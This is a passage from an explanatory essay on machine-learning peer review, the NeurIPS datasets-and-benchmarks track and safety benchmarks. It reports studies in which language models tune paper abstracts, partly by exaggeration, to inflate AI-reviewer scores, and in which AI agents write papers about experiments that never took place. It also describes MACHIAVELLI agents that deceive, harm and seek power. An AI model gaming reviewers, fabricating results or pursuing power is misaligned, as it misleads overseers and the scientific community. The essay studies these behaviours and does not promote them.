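| The authors should compare with a closed model | This makes sense only if it bears on the claim, and the model may have seen the test data |
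| The results are negative | Researchers need to know when something fails that they expected to work |
| The method is too simple | Simple solutions are preferable because they break less easily |
| The paper doesn't use the reviewer's preferred methodology | The field also needs surveys, theory, datasets and position papers |

Four of the other ten criticisms are that the results are unsurprising, contrary to expectation, not novel or without precedent. The rest are that the topic is too narrow; that the authors tested only a language other than English, made language errors, missed a reference or should have done something else; and that the paper has the limitations its authors admit to. Reviewers can evidently reject a paper for being either too familiar or too unfamiliar. The guidelines suggest that one reason is that reviewers compare a submission with a typical paper from their own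 subfield, and if that is a long paper with experimental results, they may dislike anything else.

Each of these criticisms is sometimes fair. If a paper's only claim is a new best score, reviewers have good reason to reject it when it falls short of that score. Under the same guidelines, reviewers should watch for poorly tuned baselines, and a reviewer who suspects one may have to request another experiment. A comment is a shortcut when the reviewer doesn't connect it to what the paper claims.

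At ACL 2023, such shortcuts made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with the reviews they received, but authors with bad reviews are not neutral judges. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) examined reviews directly in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*. They took 684 reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were widespread, and used GPT-4 to extract 1,776 criticisms that might be shortcuts. Two experienced doctoral students labelled 500 of these by type, with a senior researcher settling disagreements, and a model trained for the task labelled the rest.

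The most frequent shortcut was asking for extra experiments without justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. Rejection for missing the state of the art, the critics' favorite example, was not among the top three in the hand-labelled set, although it was more common in the part that the model labelled. But requests for extra experiments can have a similar effect, since the experiment will often be one more dataset or baseline.

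The study does not show what share of all reviews contain a shortcut, because GPT-4 had already selected the suspicious passages. In a check of 100 of these passages, about a quarter were harmless. The labels also involve judgement. The two annotators' agreement beyond chance was only 0.31 out of 1 at first and rose to 0.52 after they refined the annotation guidelines and added examples. Reviewers have also known since 2021 that the reviewing guidelines discourage rejecting a paper for lacking a record score, so some may let the score sway them but give a different reason.

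Purkayastha and colleagues also tested remedies in a small experiment. Two groups rewrote existing reviews to follow the guidelines, and one group also saw which passages had been labelled as shortcuts. Judges found that group's reviews more constructive and better justified, so some shortcuts may be habits that reviewers can correct once someone points them out.

### A game between authors and reviewers

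If authors supply what reviewers reward, and reviewers react to what authors submit, the two habits can reinforce each other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as an evolutionary game, in which people gradually switch to whichever strategy does better. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which may contribute more but is harder to recognize. Reviewers choose between proxy assessment and careful assessment. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research, and y the share of reviews that are proxy assessments.

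An author's payoff is the benefit of an acceptance multiplied by the chance of getting one, minus the cost of the research. The advantage of acceptance-oriented over exploratory work is then

α + βy

Here α is the advantage when every review is careful. It equals the cost saving plus the product of the benefit and the difference in acceptance chances under careful review. β measures how much the advantage grows as proxy reviews spread. It equals the benefit multiplied by how much that difference changes when reviews go from careful to proxy.

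Suppose that an acceptance is worth 10 to an author, and take the following invented figures:

| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of acceptance under careful review | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of acceptance under proxy review | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Payoff if all reviews are careful | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Payoff if all reviews are proxies | 3.0 | 0.0 |

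Exploratory work takes 0.5 more effort, but its chance of acceptance under careful review is 0.10 higher, so α = 0.5 − 10 × 0.10 = −0.5. Under proxy review, acceptance-oriented work has the higher chance by 0.25. This is a shift of 0.35 in its favor, so β = 10 × 0.35 = 3.5. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work, −0.5 + 3.5y, becomes positive once y exceeds 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14%. In this example, exploratory work becomes the worse choice once more than one review in seven is a proxy review, even though careful reviewers prefer it.

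For reviewers, the advantage of proxy assessment is

γ + κx

The first number, γ, is the time a reviewer saves at the basic workload, minus what careful reviewing is worth to them and any added downside of proxy assessment, such as embarrassment. The second, κ, is the additional time saved when acceptance-oriented authors increase the workload. Suppose that a reviewer gets four papers if all authors explore and eight if none do, that proxy assessment saves 0.5 per paper, and that careful reviewing is worth 3 in total. Then γ = 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 and κ = 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2, so the reviewer is better off with proxy assessment once more than half of the authors do acceptance-oriented work.

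With these numbers, the community settles into one of two stable outcomes. If 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented work and 10% of reviews rely on proxies, both shares are below their thresholds and shrink towards zero. If they start at 60% and 20%, both grow until nearly all authors write for acceptance and nearly all reviewers use proxies. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. The community can get stuck in the second outcome even if nobody wants it, because an author who switches to exploratory work alone gets no reward, and a reviewer who switches to careful reviewing only works longer.

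The second outcome isn't necessarily worse for science. Its acceptance rate in the example is 40%, compared with 30% in the first outcome, so it produces less scientific value only if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth less than three quarters of an exploratory one. Hardt, who credits benchmark competition with much of the field's progress, might say it is worth more.

The second outcome is hard to escape. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a conference in this example would have to arrange careful reviews for about 86% of papers to make exploratory work worthwhile again. It could also give careful reviewers a reward greater than 1, perhaps through the formal credit that Kim and colleagues propose. The reward could stop once enough people had changed their habits, but if it stopped too early, the community would return to the second outcome.

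The model illustrates a mechanism and is not fitted to data. Liu and colleagues' own illustrative values, α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, put their threshold at 25%. The invented example also gives 25% if acceptance-oriented work has a 0.25 chance under proxy review instead of 0.40. Nobody has measured these chances for real conferences, so nobody knows which side of the thresholds machine learning is on.

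Two of the basic model's assumptions are also doubtful. First, it lets the number of accepted papers rise freely, whereas conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions whatever authors do. When Liu and colleagues capped acceptances, one of their simulations ended with nearly all reviews careful and a quarter of authors still doing acceptance-oriented work. Second, the model assumes that acceptance-oriented work adds to each reviewer's load. This effect weakens if conferences recruit reviewers as fast as submissions grow, as the steady load of four papers per reviewer suggests. Without this effect, the second outcome cannot sustain itself.

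### Reviews written by AI and papers tuned to please them

Language models can strengthen the link again, because a proxy review takes almost no effort with them. Reviewers clearly use them, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that words such as "commendable" became much more frequent in ICLR reviews after ChatGPT appeared. They also found a significant increase in reviews without typos. Reviewers who only had a model correct their English would leave the same traces, so we cannot tell from these signs how many used it to judge the paper. ACL Rolling Review lists AI-generated reviews among the offences for which a reviewer can lose the right to submit.

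AI reviewers have their own easily checked signs of merit. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Shin and colleagues (2025), in which language models paid more attention to technical validity than human experts did, and less to novelty. They also cite Machado (2026), who studied 139 Austrian grant proposals and found that human reviewers tended to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o did not. A reviewer who delegates to such a model may therefore unintentionally disadvantage exploratory work.

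Authors can also tune a paper to an AI reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them from ICLR 2025 and half written by AI. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote several versions of an abstract, an AI reviewer scored the paper with each, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The model used three strategies: rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. The AI reviewer then wrote eight new reviews of the paper with each old and new abstract.

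For about 38% of the papers, the best of the three strategies raised the rating by a statistically significant amount. The average gain for these papers was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Soundness ratings also rose, although the experiments had not changed. Trying three strategies on each paper makes a false positive more likely, but at the usual 5% threshold, chance would account for at most about 14% of the papers. The procedure takes about five minutes, costs about a dollar, and often also works on an AI reviewer that wasn't used for tuning. Both reviewers were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may be harder to fool.

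Researchers can invent results as well as polish them. In a test by Jiang and colleagues (2026), which Liu and colleagues also describe, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Several reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

Reviewers who read carefully would do better, but perhaps not by much if they see only the paper. Luo and colleagues (2026), also cited by Liu and colleagues, examined automated research systems for faults such as choosing a convenient benchmark or reporting only the best of many runs. An auditor with only the manuscript judged 53.7% of cases correctly, compared with 81.5% for an auditor who also had records of how the system had done the work. Conferences rarely give reviewers such records, and reading them would take extra time, which reviewers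 use proxy assessment to save.

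## How new datasets and benchmarks became publishable in their own right

Reviewers who rely on benchmark scores need someone to build the benchmarks, but until 2021 that work rarely led to a NeurIPS paper. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) proposed a separate track for it in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They estimated that fewer than five accepted papers a year introduced a dataset, and that about ten more systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. In a later talk, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren reported that 4 dataset papers and 10 benchmark papers were among 1,903 accepted, or 0.7%.

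### Why dataset papers were hard to place

The founders of the track, Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Serena Yeung of Stanford University, said that researchers relied on a handful of famous datasets partly because of the demand for record scores. A state-of-the-art result on one of these datasets helped to get a paper accepted. Tests on lesser-known data from real applications were harder to publish, and the field valued them less. As a result, many researchers tested their algorithms only on toy problems or on biased data that happened to be available.

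They also blamed review rules written for papers about algorithms. NeurIPS reviewed papers double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. That is often impossible for a dataset, because the website hosting it may identify its creators. The rules also left out checks that matter for data, such as how the authors collected it, whether it is biased and whether it will still be available in a few years. In the talk, Vanschoren says the rules on anonymity and hosting alone led to the rejection of most good dataset work, but gives no count. If that is right, reviewers' preference for high scores was only part of the problem, and changing the rules could fix much of the rest.

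Vanschoren thought inventing a new kind of academic credit would be difficult. The founders instead offered dataset builders the reward that machine learning researchers already wanted, a NeurIPS paper.

### What the new track asked for

In the first call for papers, NeurIPS (2021) promised reviews as strict as the main track's but better suited to data. Reviewers would know the authors' names, and they would consider four things:

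- the utility and quality of the work, including its impact, originality and relevance to the conference
- the documentation, which for a dataset covers how the authors collected it and how others should use it, and for a benchmark has to let others reproduce the results
- access, including a convincing plan for hosting, licensing and maintaining the data
- ethics and responsible use

Authors could meet all of these criteria without a new method or a better score, and probably without establishing construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its authors say it measures. The 1,000 dangerous requests in the student's table, for example, could be original, well documented, public and ethically collected without resembling real attacks. A careful reviewer might object to this under the quality criterion, but none of the criteria specifically required authors to establish construct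 validity.

In 2021 the track's accepted papers appeared in separate proceedings. Since 2022 NeurIPS has included them in its main proceedings, which makes them easier to present to a hiring committee as ordinary NeurIPS papers. Vanschoren worried that they would be treated as second-class, and recalls that holding them to the same standard as other NeurIPS papers was the hardest part, because the track's reviewers were less experienced.

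### Submissions and acceptances

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported 484 submissions for the track's first year. The later figures in the table come from NeurIPS (2022), NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
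| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | not given | not given |

The number of papers accepted in 2024 was calculated from the published acceptance rate. For 2022, the 2023 NeurIPS fact sheet lists 487 submissions, but only a total of 447 matches the acceptance rate NeurIPS announced in 2022.

In its first year, the track accepted more than twelve times as many papers as the 14 Vanschoren had counted. Few research groups can build a large dataset within a few months of an announcement, so many of these papers probably came from projects already under way that had lacked a good venue. The chairs later described submissions as doubling every year through 2024, but submissions fell slightly in the second year.

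Since 2023, the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track has grown only a little faster than the conference. It received 7.4% of the combined submissions to it and the main track in 2023, and 8.5% in 2025. Some of its growth also has a cause outside NeurIPS. Language models quickly reach near-perfect scores on existing tests, which then no longer separate good models from better ones, so researchers have to write new tests.

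Dataset papers were at first accepted at a higher rate than main-track papers. In 2023, the dataset track accepted 32.6% of submissions, compared with 26.1% in the main track. The chairs then deliberately aligned the dataset track's standards with the main track's, and in 2024 the rates were 25.3% and 25.8%. Similar rates do not show that the two kinds of paper are equally hard to get accepted, because different people write them and the share of weak papers may differ.

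### Publishing a score instead of beating one

The track let researchers publish a benchmark as a paper's main contribution. Suppose a model trained with the student's method had refused 87% of dangerous requests, slightly less than the 88.4% for Method A. Many main-track reviewers would have held that against the paper. But if the student had written the 1,000 requests, the student could have submitted them as a benchmark, with Method A and its rivals as the first entries on a leaderboard. A new benchmark has no earlier scores, so reviewers can't reject the paper for failing to beat one. Anyone who later competes on the benchmark will also have to cite it, whereas a record-breaking method may be out of date within months.

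Safety researchers have published in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track. In 2023 it included DecodingTrust, a collection of tests for toxic language, bias, privacy leaks and other faults in OpenAI's GPT models, and BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. JailbreakBench, which compares attacks that trick chatbots into answering dangerous requests, followed in 2024 with its own leaderboard.

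It is unclear how much of the track concerns safety. Vanschoren and Yeung's breakdown of the 2021 papers has no category for it. The closest is a group covering meta-analyses, ethics and explainability, with 15% of the papers, but safety work could also be under language, reinforcement learning or "various other topics". Anyone counting from the abstracts would first have to decide whether privacy and bias belong to safety, which would greatly affect how they classify a collection like DecodingTrust.

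Without a record score, reviewers have less evidence by which to judge these papers. According to the chairs' report on 2025, a dataset paper is rarely wrong in the way a proof can be, and opinions differ on whether a dataset for a small field is worth as much as one for a popular problem. The chairs thought this pushed reviewers' scores up and closer together, so they asked senior area chairs to rank the papers they oversaw and to describe the merits of any paper below the track's average score of 4.25.

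Some old reviewing habits persisted in the datasets and benchmarks track. After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed the track's authors and reviewers. A quarter of the 851 authors who replied said that the quality of reviews needed to improve. Their complaints included AI-generated comments and too much emphasis on novel methods over practical impact. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 11% had judged a dataset from the paper alone. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and those who did may well be the more conscientious ones.

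### From datasets to evaluations

NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs, who still included Vanschoren, argued that scientific conclusions often depend as much on what researchers measure, and under which assumptions, as on model design. They also attributed many disputes about reproducibility to differences in how people test. They therefore made evaluation itself an object of study. Their definition of evaluation includes benchmarks, user studies, audits, simulators and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

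They also wrote that a submission need not introduce a new model or "beat a baseline".

Comparing the calls of NeurIPS (2025) and NeurIPS (2026) shows what changed for safety research. The examples in the first column are invented.

| Possible safety paper | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| A new set of dangerous requests | Invited | Invited, if the authors explain which claims it can support |
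| An audit that finds wrong labels in an existing set | Invited | Invited |
| Evidence that a refusal benchmark does not predict refusals in real use | Invited problems with datasets, without naming benchmarks | Invited, as a failure of an existing benchmark |
| A study of whether near-perfect refusal scores still mean anything | Named only ways to deal with test material leaking into training data | Invited, as a study of saturation |
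| A comparison showing that two ways of grading refusals rank chatbots differently | Invited new benchmark designs, but not comparisons of existing ones | Invited |
| A repetition or stress test of a published safety evaluation | Not mentioned | Invited |
| A red-teaming exercise or a user study | Not mentioned | Invited |
| A negative result from experiments | Not mentioned | Invited |

Both lists are open-ended, so the 2025 chairs might have accepted some papers that their call did not mention. The founders had already invited audits of datasets in 2021. The main additions are criticism of benchmarks, repeated evaluations, red-teaming and negative results.

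The instructions to reviewers also changed. NeurIPS (2026) has them judge each submission by its type of contribution. For a benchmark, they consider whether it changes how the field measures progress. For a new metric, a fresh framing can be original enough. For user studies and red-teaming, a better understanding of safety explicitly counts towards significance. Reviewers must also consider which claims an evaluation supports and where those claims stop holding. This is much closer to checking construct validity than anything in the 2021 criteria. They may not use AI for any of this, although the main track was running an experiment with approved AI assistance.

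### Limits of the new scope

Negative results in the main track must contradict a widely held belief, but this track accepts them if they bring new insight and rest on thorough experiments (NeurIPS, 2026). The track's FAQ gives failures of benchmarks and of AI systems in use as examples. An impossibility theorem belongs in the main track. A paper on a safety method that didn't work is a less certain case, since readers would have to learn something about evaluation from it, not only about the method.

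Scores still matter for datasets meant for training, such as examples of good behaviour for a chatbot to imitate. Authors have to show that the data improves results on a stated task or metric. NeurIPS lists alignment among the things such data might improve, but rules out datasets that only have "potential".

Openness rules are more awkward for safety researchers than for most others. A team may want to keep its test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. NeurIPS lets the team withhold some of them, but the main contribution must be the released part. It permits restricted access to sensitive data only as an exception, through an established procedure that a large section of the public can use. A test built on instructions for making weapons would have trouble meeting that condition. A benchmark suite must also include working code when it is submitted, but an analysis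 may leave its code out if the paper has enough detail for reviewers to assess its claims. This may help researchers at companies that do not release internal code.

Double-blind review is now the default, despite the founders' original objection to it. Only papers centred on a dataset that cannot be anonymized are exempt. Benchmark authors have to hide their identity as well as they can.

### Results so far

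NeurIPS sent out decisions for the renamed track on 24 September 2026, but it does not appear to have published submission or acceptance numbers by early December. The conference runs from 6 to 13 December across three sites, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026).

It is too early to tell whether the new scope has changed what people work on. Full papers were due on 6 May, three weeks after submissions opened, so many authors must have started their projects before they knew about the change. Earlier experience also suggests caution, because the founders invited audits and critical analyses of datasets from the beginning, yet about 80% of the papers accepted in 2021 and 84% of those accepted in 2025 introduced a new dataset, alone or with a benchmark. The two counts may use slightly different categories, but other kinds of work had evidently not become common after four years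 of invitations. Any effect of the new call should show first in the papers that introduce no dataset, which made up at most 16% of those accepted in 2025.

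## How safety problems were recast as benchmarks

The new NeurIPS track made benchmarks easier to publish, but some safety researchers already had a reason to write them. They wanted other machine learning researchers to work on safety, and believed those researchers would do so only if they had something to compete on. They used benchmark framing, which means stating a safety concern as a dataset and a metric on which methods can compete.

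### The argument for metrics

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, drafted the center's *Devising ML Metrics* with Thomas Woodside in 2022. The paper starts from the premise that metrics drive machine learning, and argues that anyone who wants to make a new topic popular therefore has to find a metric that tracks progress on it and build a benchmark around that metric. Hendrycks had already done this as one of the creators of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge for language models.

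Supporters of the approach see machine learning as mostly engineering. In their view, theory predicts little, so researchers try many ideas, keep the few that work, and need a quick, easy way to tell whether a change helped. Supporters also expect good datasets to outlast methods, since most techniques for processing language from before 2018 are already obsolete. A safety researcher who doesn't know what future systems will look like might therefore contribute more by building a test than by developing a method.

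Hendrycks and Woodside give advice on designing benchmarks. A benchmark should have one headline number, even if it covers several kinds of task, because researchers will not remember a dozen. (Oh later found that such averages often hide which model is better at most tasks.) It should include enough test items, usually a few thousand, to detect an improvement of 1%. Current systems should do badly on it, so designers should remove whatever those systems already solve. The paper that introduces it should report a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it, to show that progress is possible. Scoring should not depend on human raters, who are expensive and whose use requires ethics approval at universities. Hendrycks and Woodside also think that needing raters suggests the designers have no clear idea of what good performance is.

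Most of this would also help a paper pass peer review. A hurried reviewer gets a number, a baseline and a method that improves on it, even though the paper's real contribution is the test. But Hendrycks and Woodside were trying to attract users. They mention peer review as a defence against people who game a benchmark, and they consider it unreliable because reviewers sometimes don't know enough to catch the gaming.

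Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had already listed what researchers might measure. Jacob Steinhardt, who had criticized the field's scholarship with Lipton three years earlier, was one of the authors. They divided safety into four areas:

- robustness, or withstanding attacks and rare events
- monitoring, or detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour
- alignment
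- systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks

Many of the paper's proposals are for tests, including simulated disasters and a growing collection of checks for hazardous abilities. The paper even suggests a possible test for "value clarification", which means working out what a system should aim for as people's moral views change. Researchers could start by building a system that scores highly in the philosophy olympiad, a contest for school students.

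They also rated twelve problems for importance, neglect and tractability. Three got the top mark for tractability: detecting anomalies, getting systems to act on the values they have learned, and machine learning for cybersecurity. Value clarification and unintended consequences got the lowest, meaning even a large effort would probably achieve little for now, possibly because the necessary concepts are missing. Both were also among the most neglected, judging by how few papers on them appeared at leading conferences. They wrote that newcomers may be more useful on popular problems that are ready to work on. That is reasonable advice for a doctoral student, but it sends new people mostly to problems that somebody has already made measurable.

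Hendrycks and colleagues knew that this could go wrong. They quote Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and one of their examples is academics who chase citation counts at the expense of real impact. They also describe a case within safety research, where work on adversarial attacks (altering an input to fool a system) had concentrated on alterations below a small mathematical limit. The limit makes defences easy to compare, but somebody hiding malicious software from a detector has no reason to stay below it.

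At first, few safety researchers followed the advice. Other supporters complained that benchmarks were everywhere in machine learning except in safety research, and doubted that enough good ones would appear without deliberate effort.

### MACHIAVELLI, from concern to results table

Pan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, presented the MACHIAVELLI benchmark at ICML in 2023. It illustrates what researchers gain and lose when they turn a safety concern into a test.

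One safety concern is that an AI system trained to achieve goals might learn to deceive people, harm them or gather power because doing so helps it succeed. In this form, the concern is an argument about how systems will behave, and a reviewer can do little more than decide whether it sounds plausible.

The first step was to find a measurable stand-in. Pan and colleagues chose the unethical actions that an agent takes while trying to score points in text-based adventure games. In each scene the agent reads a passage of the story and picks an action from a list. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used the benchmark later and summarize its definitions. An ethical violation is an action that breaks a rule fixed in advance, such as a rule against stealing, and there are 13 kinds. Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse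 off. Power has four sources:

power = average over playthroughs of (physical energy + money + effect on others' well-being + social influence)

Each of the four terms is a total over all the scenes of a playthrough.

Reviewers can now recompute the result from a record of the game, and they can dispute a definition, such as whether it makes sense to add energy to money. But the benchmark leaves out much of the original concern. The agent lies to fictional characters, not to the people supervising it. The games' writers decided which choices earn points, and therefore whether ruthlessness is rewarded. *BELLS* (2024), a paper on testing safeguards for language models, notes that MACHIAVELLI does not aim to portray a realistic setting in which an application could plausibly cause harm.

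The next step was to annotate the benchmark's 572,322 scenes, which come from 134 games. Reviewers can read a sample and check whether they agree with the labels. However, the labels describe single actions, so an agent that did harm through a long series of innocent-looking steps would be marked for few violations. The total number of violations is a count of scenes, so a killing and a lie each add one. Hard moral cases can also be excluded. When Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels, they discarded the examples on which annotators had not reached a consensus.

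The designers then needed baselines. In the original experiments, as *AI Deception* (2023) summarizes them, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) without ethical restrictions achieved their goals best and behaved least ethically. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethical behaviour. Mujtaba and colleagues ran similar agents on ten of the 30 test games and added their own method.

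| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4 | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.0 |
| New method, half weight | 15.6 | 96.4 | 102.5 | 100.1 |
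| New method, full weight | 11.9 | 87.9 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| Agent that can see the labels | 13.1 | 89.4 | 66.4 | 82.3 |

In the last three columns, an agent that chooses at random scores 100, and lower is better. This scale makes games of different lengths comparable, but random choice is a questionable moral standard, so an agent that scores 90 is not necessarily well behaved.

The artificial conscience is one of the methods from the original paper. During training, a classifier flags harmful actions, and the agent's estimate of their value drops by a fixed penalty. Mujtaba and colleagues leave training alone and intervene when the agent chooses an action:

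probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The weight α, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how the agent's and the classifier's probabilities are mixed. Suppose the agent would steal with probability 0.8 and ask politely with probability 0.2, while the classifier, which favours harmless actions, assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the agent steals with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The agent doesn't need retraining, and a user can choose which kind of harm to discourage. The same formula can also increase harm. Deception and killing rose almost to the level of the agents trained only for points when Mujtaba and colleagues used it to push agents that had a conscience towards harm.

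A reviewer can now quickly see whether the new method beats the old one, or at least that it does better on one measure and worse on another. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience in ethical behaviour, and at half weight it does have fewer violations, 100.1 against 105.7. But the artificial conscience had already removed about 91% of the violations above the random level while keeping 93% of the points. At half weight, the new method removes nearly all of the rest but loses almost half of the points, and at full weight it scores no better than random choices. Its advantage is clearer on some individual harms, such as killing, where the level is 50.4 at full weight, compared with 102.3 for the artificial conscience.

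Which agent is better depends on how many points a violation is worth, which the benchmark does not specify. The single headline number that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend would rank the agents, but someone would first have to decide how to weigh game points against killings.

The last row shows how much room other researchers have to improve. An agent with access to the labels still commits 82.3% as many violations as a random one, partly because each such agent avoids only one kind of harm. Avoiding one harm can also increase another, because the games often offer a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to violence. A later team could try to reduce all the kinds of harm together, publish a lower number and cite everyone in the table. The team would be competing on behaviour in adventure games, and success would be weak evidence about whether a capable system would deceive its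 developers.

Readers can easily forget the steps between a result in one experimental environment and a claim about agents in general. *BELLS* describes MACHIAVELLI as an experimental environment, but *AI Deception* presents results from it as demonstrating an "empirical tendency of goal-seeking agents to learn unethical behaviors".

### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

By January 2026, safety benchmarks were common enough that *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) could review 210 of them, drawing on ideas from safety engineering.

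| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test single, isolated exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| State explicitly which risks they cover | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

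The 170 benchmarks in the second row test for dangers that researchers already understand, for example by using a list of tricks known to make chatbots misbehave. Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar danger, often with automatically generated attacks. Five test for a problem known from other research but usually left out of safety tests, such as a model's failure on unfamiliar data. Only two search for failures nobody had predicted. One used language models to write large numbers of test questions and found several unexpected behaviours, and the other let many agents interact.

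A pass rate treats all failures alike. Safety engineers usually estimate risk from how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues show how much the first part matters by combining refusal rates with the frequency of each kind of request in a large collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, had refused 82.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looked about equally safe on both. But 5.93% of real requests involved sexual content and only 0.79% involved violence or extremism:

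- sexual content: (1 − 0.826) × 0.0593 = 0.0103
- violence or extremism: (1 − 0.847) × 0.0079 = 0.0012

That is about ten bad answers per 1,000 requests in one category and one in the other. The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and Yu and colleagues warn that the conversations are not a representative sample. The estimate also leaves out severity, and one answer that helps an extremist may do more harm than ten explicit stories.

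One estimate that takes severity into account found that copyright violations could cost a platform with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year. It multiplies a failure rate of roughly 1% by the share of requests that try to trick the model, the share of violations that end up in court, the number of requests and a typical award of damages. Replacing the typical award with one near the low or high end of past awards changes the total by a factor of 100 in either direction, so a developer who knows only the failure rate knows little about the risk.

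Researchers rarely give a usable account of the uncertainty in safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found uncertainty acknowledged in 198 of the 210 benchmarks, but typically in a disclaimer. Researchers who address it mostly check whether their human or automated graders agree. Some report confidence intervals, and a few repeat the test or vary the wording of the prompts.

The student's results table, from the example in the first section, shows what such an interval would add. The new method refused 91.3% of 1,000 dangerous requests and Method A refused 88.4%. If the two systems' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

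√(0.913 × 0.087 / 1,000 + 0.884 × 0.116 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0135

or 1.35 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the lead of 2.9 points then runs from about 0.3 to 5.5 points. The student probably has a real improvement, but it might be a tiny one. A lead of 1 point would have been indistinguishable from chance, which is why Hendrycks and Woodside ask for thousands of test items. The interval covers only the luck of which requests ended up in the test.

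Yu and colleagues' percentages are inexact because the papers they reviewed were not a random sample. They searched conference proceedings and preprints for papers that mention "benchmark" and a safety-related word such as "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They then coded papers until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding what kinds of weakness exist, but not for estimating how common each one is. They divided the coding among themselves, and a second author checked each assignment. Their definition of safety includes bias and privacy, so the figures could differ for tests of catastrophic risks alone. Because every paper had to mention a benchmark, the review doesn't measure what share of safety research uses benchmarks.

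### Whether the tests measure safety

Weak construct validity is a problem well beyond safety. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They filtered 46,114 papers by keyword and with a language model, and 29 experts then reviewed the papers that remained. Two experts independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 out of 1, so the individual percentages are approximate.

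Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and only 53.4% with any evidence of construct validity. Definitions of what was being measured came with 78.2%, but the experts judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often had this problem because researchers disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

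Bean and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as random sampling of test items and separate scores for separate abilities. They also recommend that authors study the errors models make. For example, if a chatbot fails a harmlessness test mostly because it misreads the required answer format, the test is partly measuring the ability to follow that format.

Safety tests are especially likely to measure general ability by accident. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. On such a benchmark, a developer can simply train a bigger model and report the result as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. *Safetywashing* adds that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test can be unrelated to both capability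 and safety.

Greater capability can also make a system more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. A test that rewards only correct answers would rank GPT-5 higher, but a developer deciding whether to release it would also need to know that it can produce such material.

### Reviewers, cost and plain difficulty

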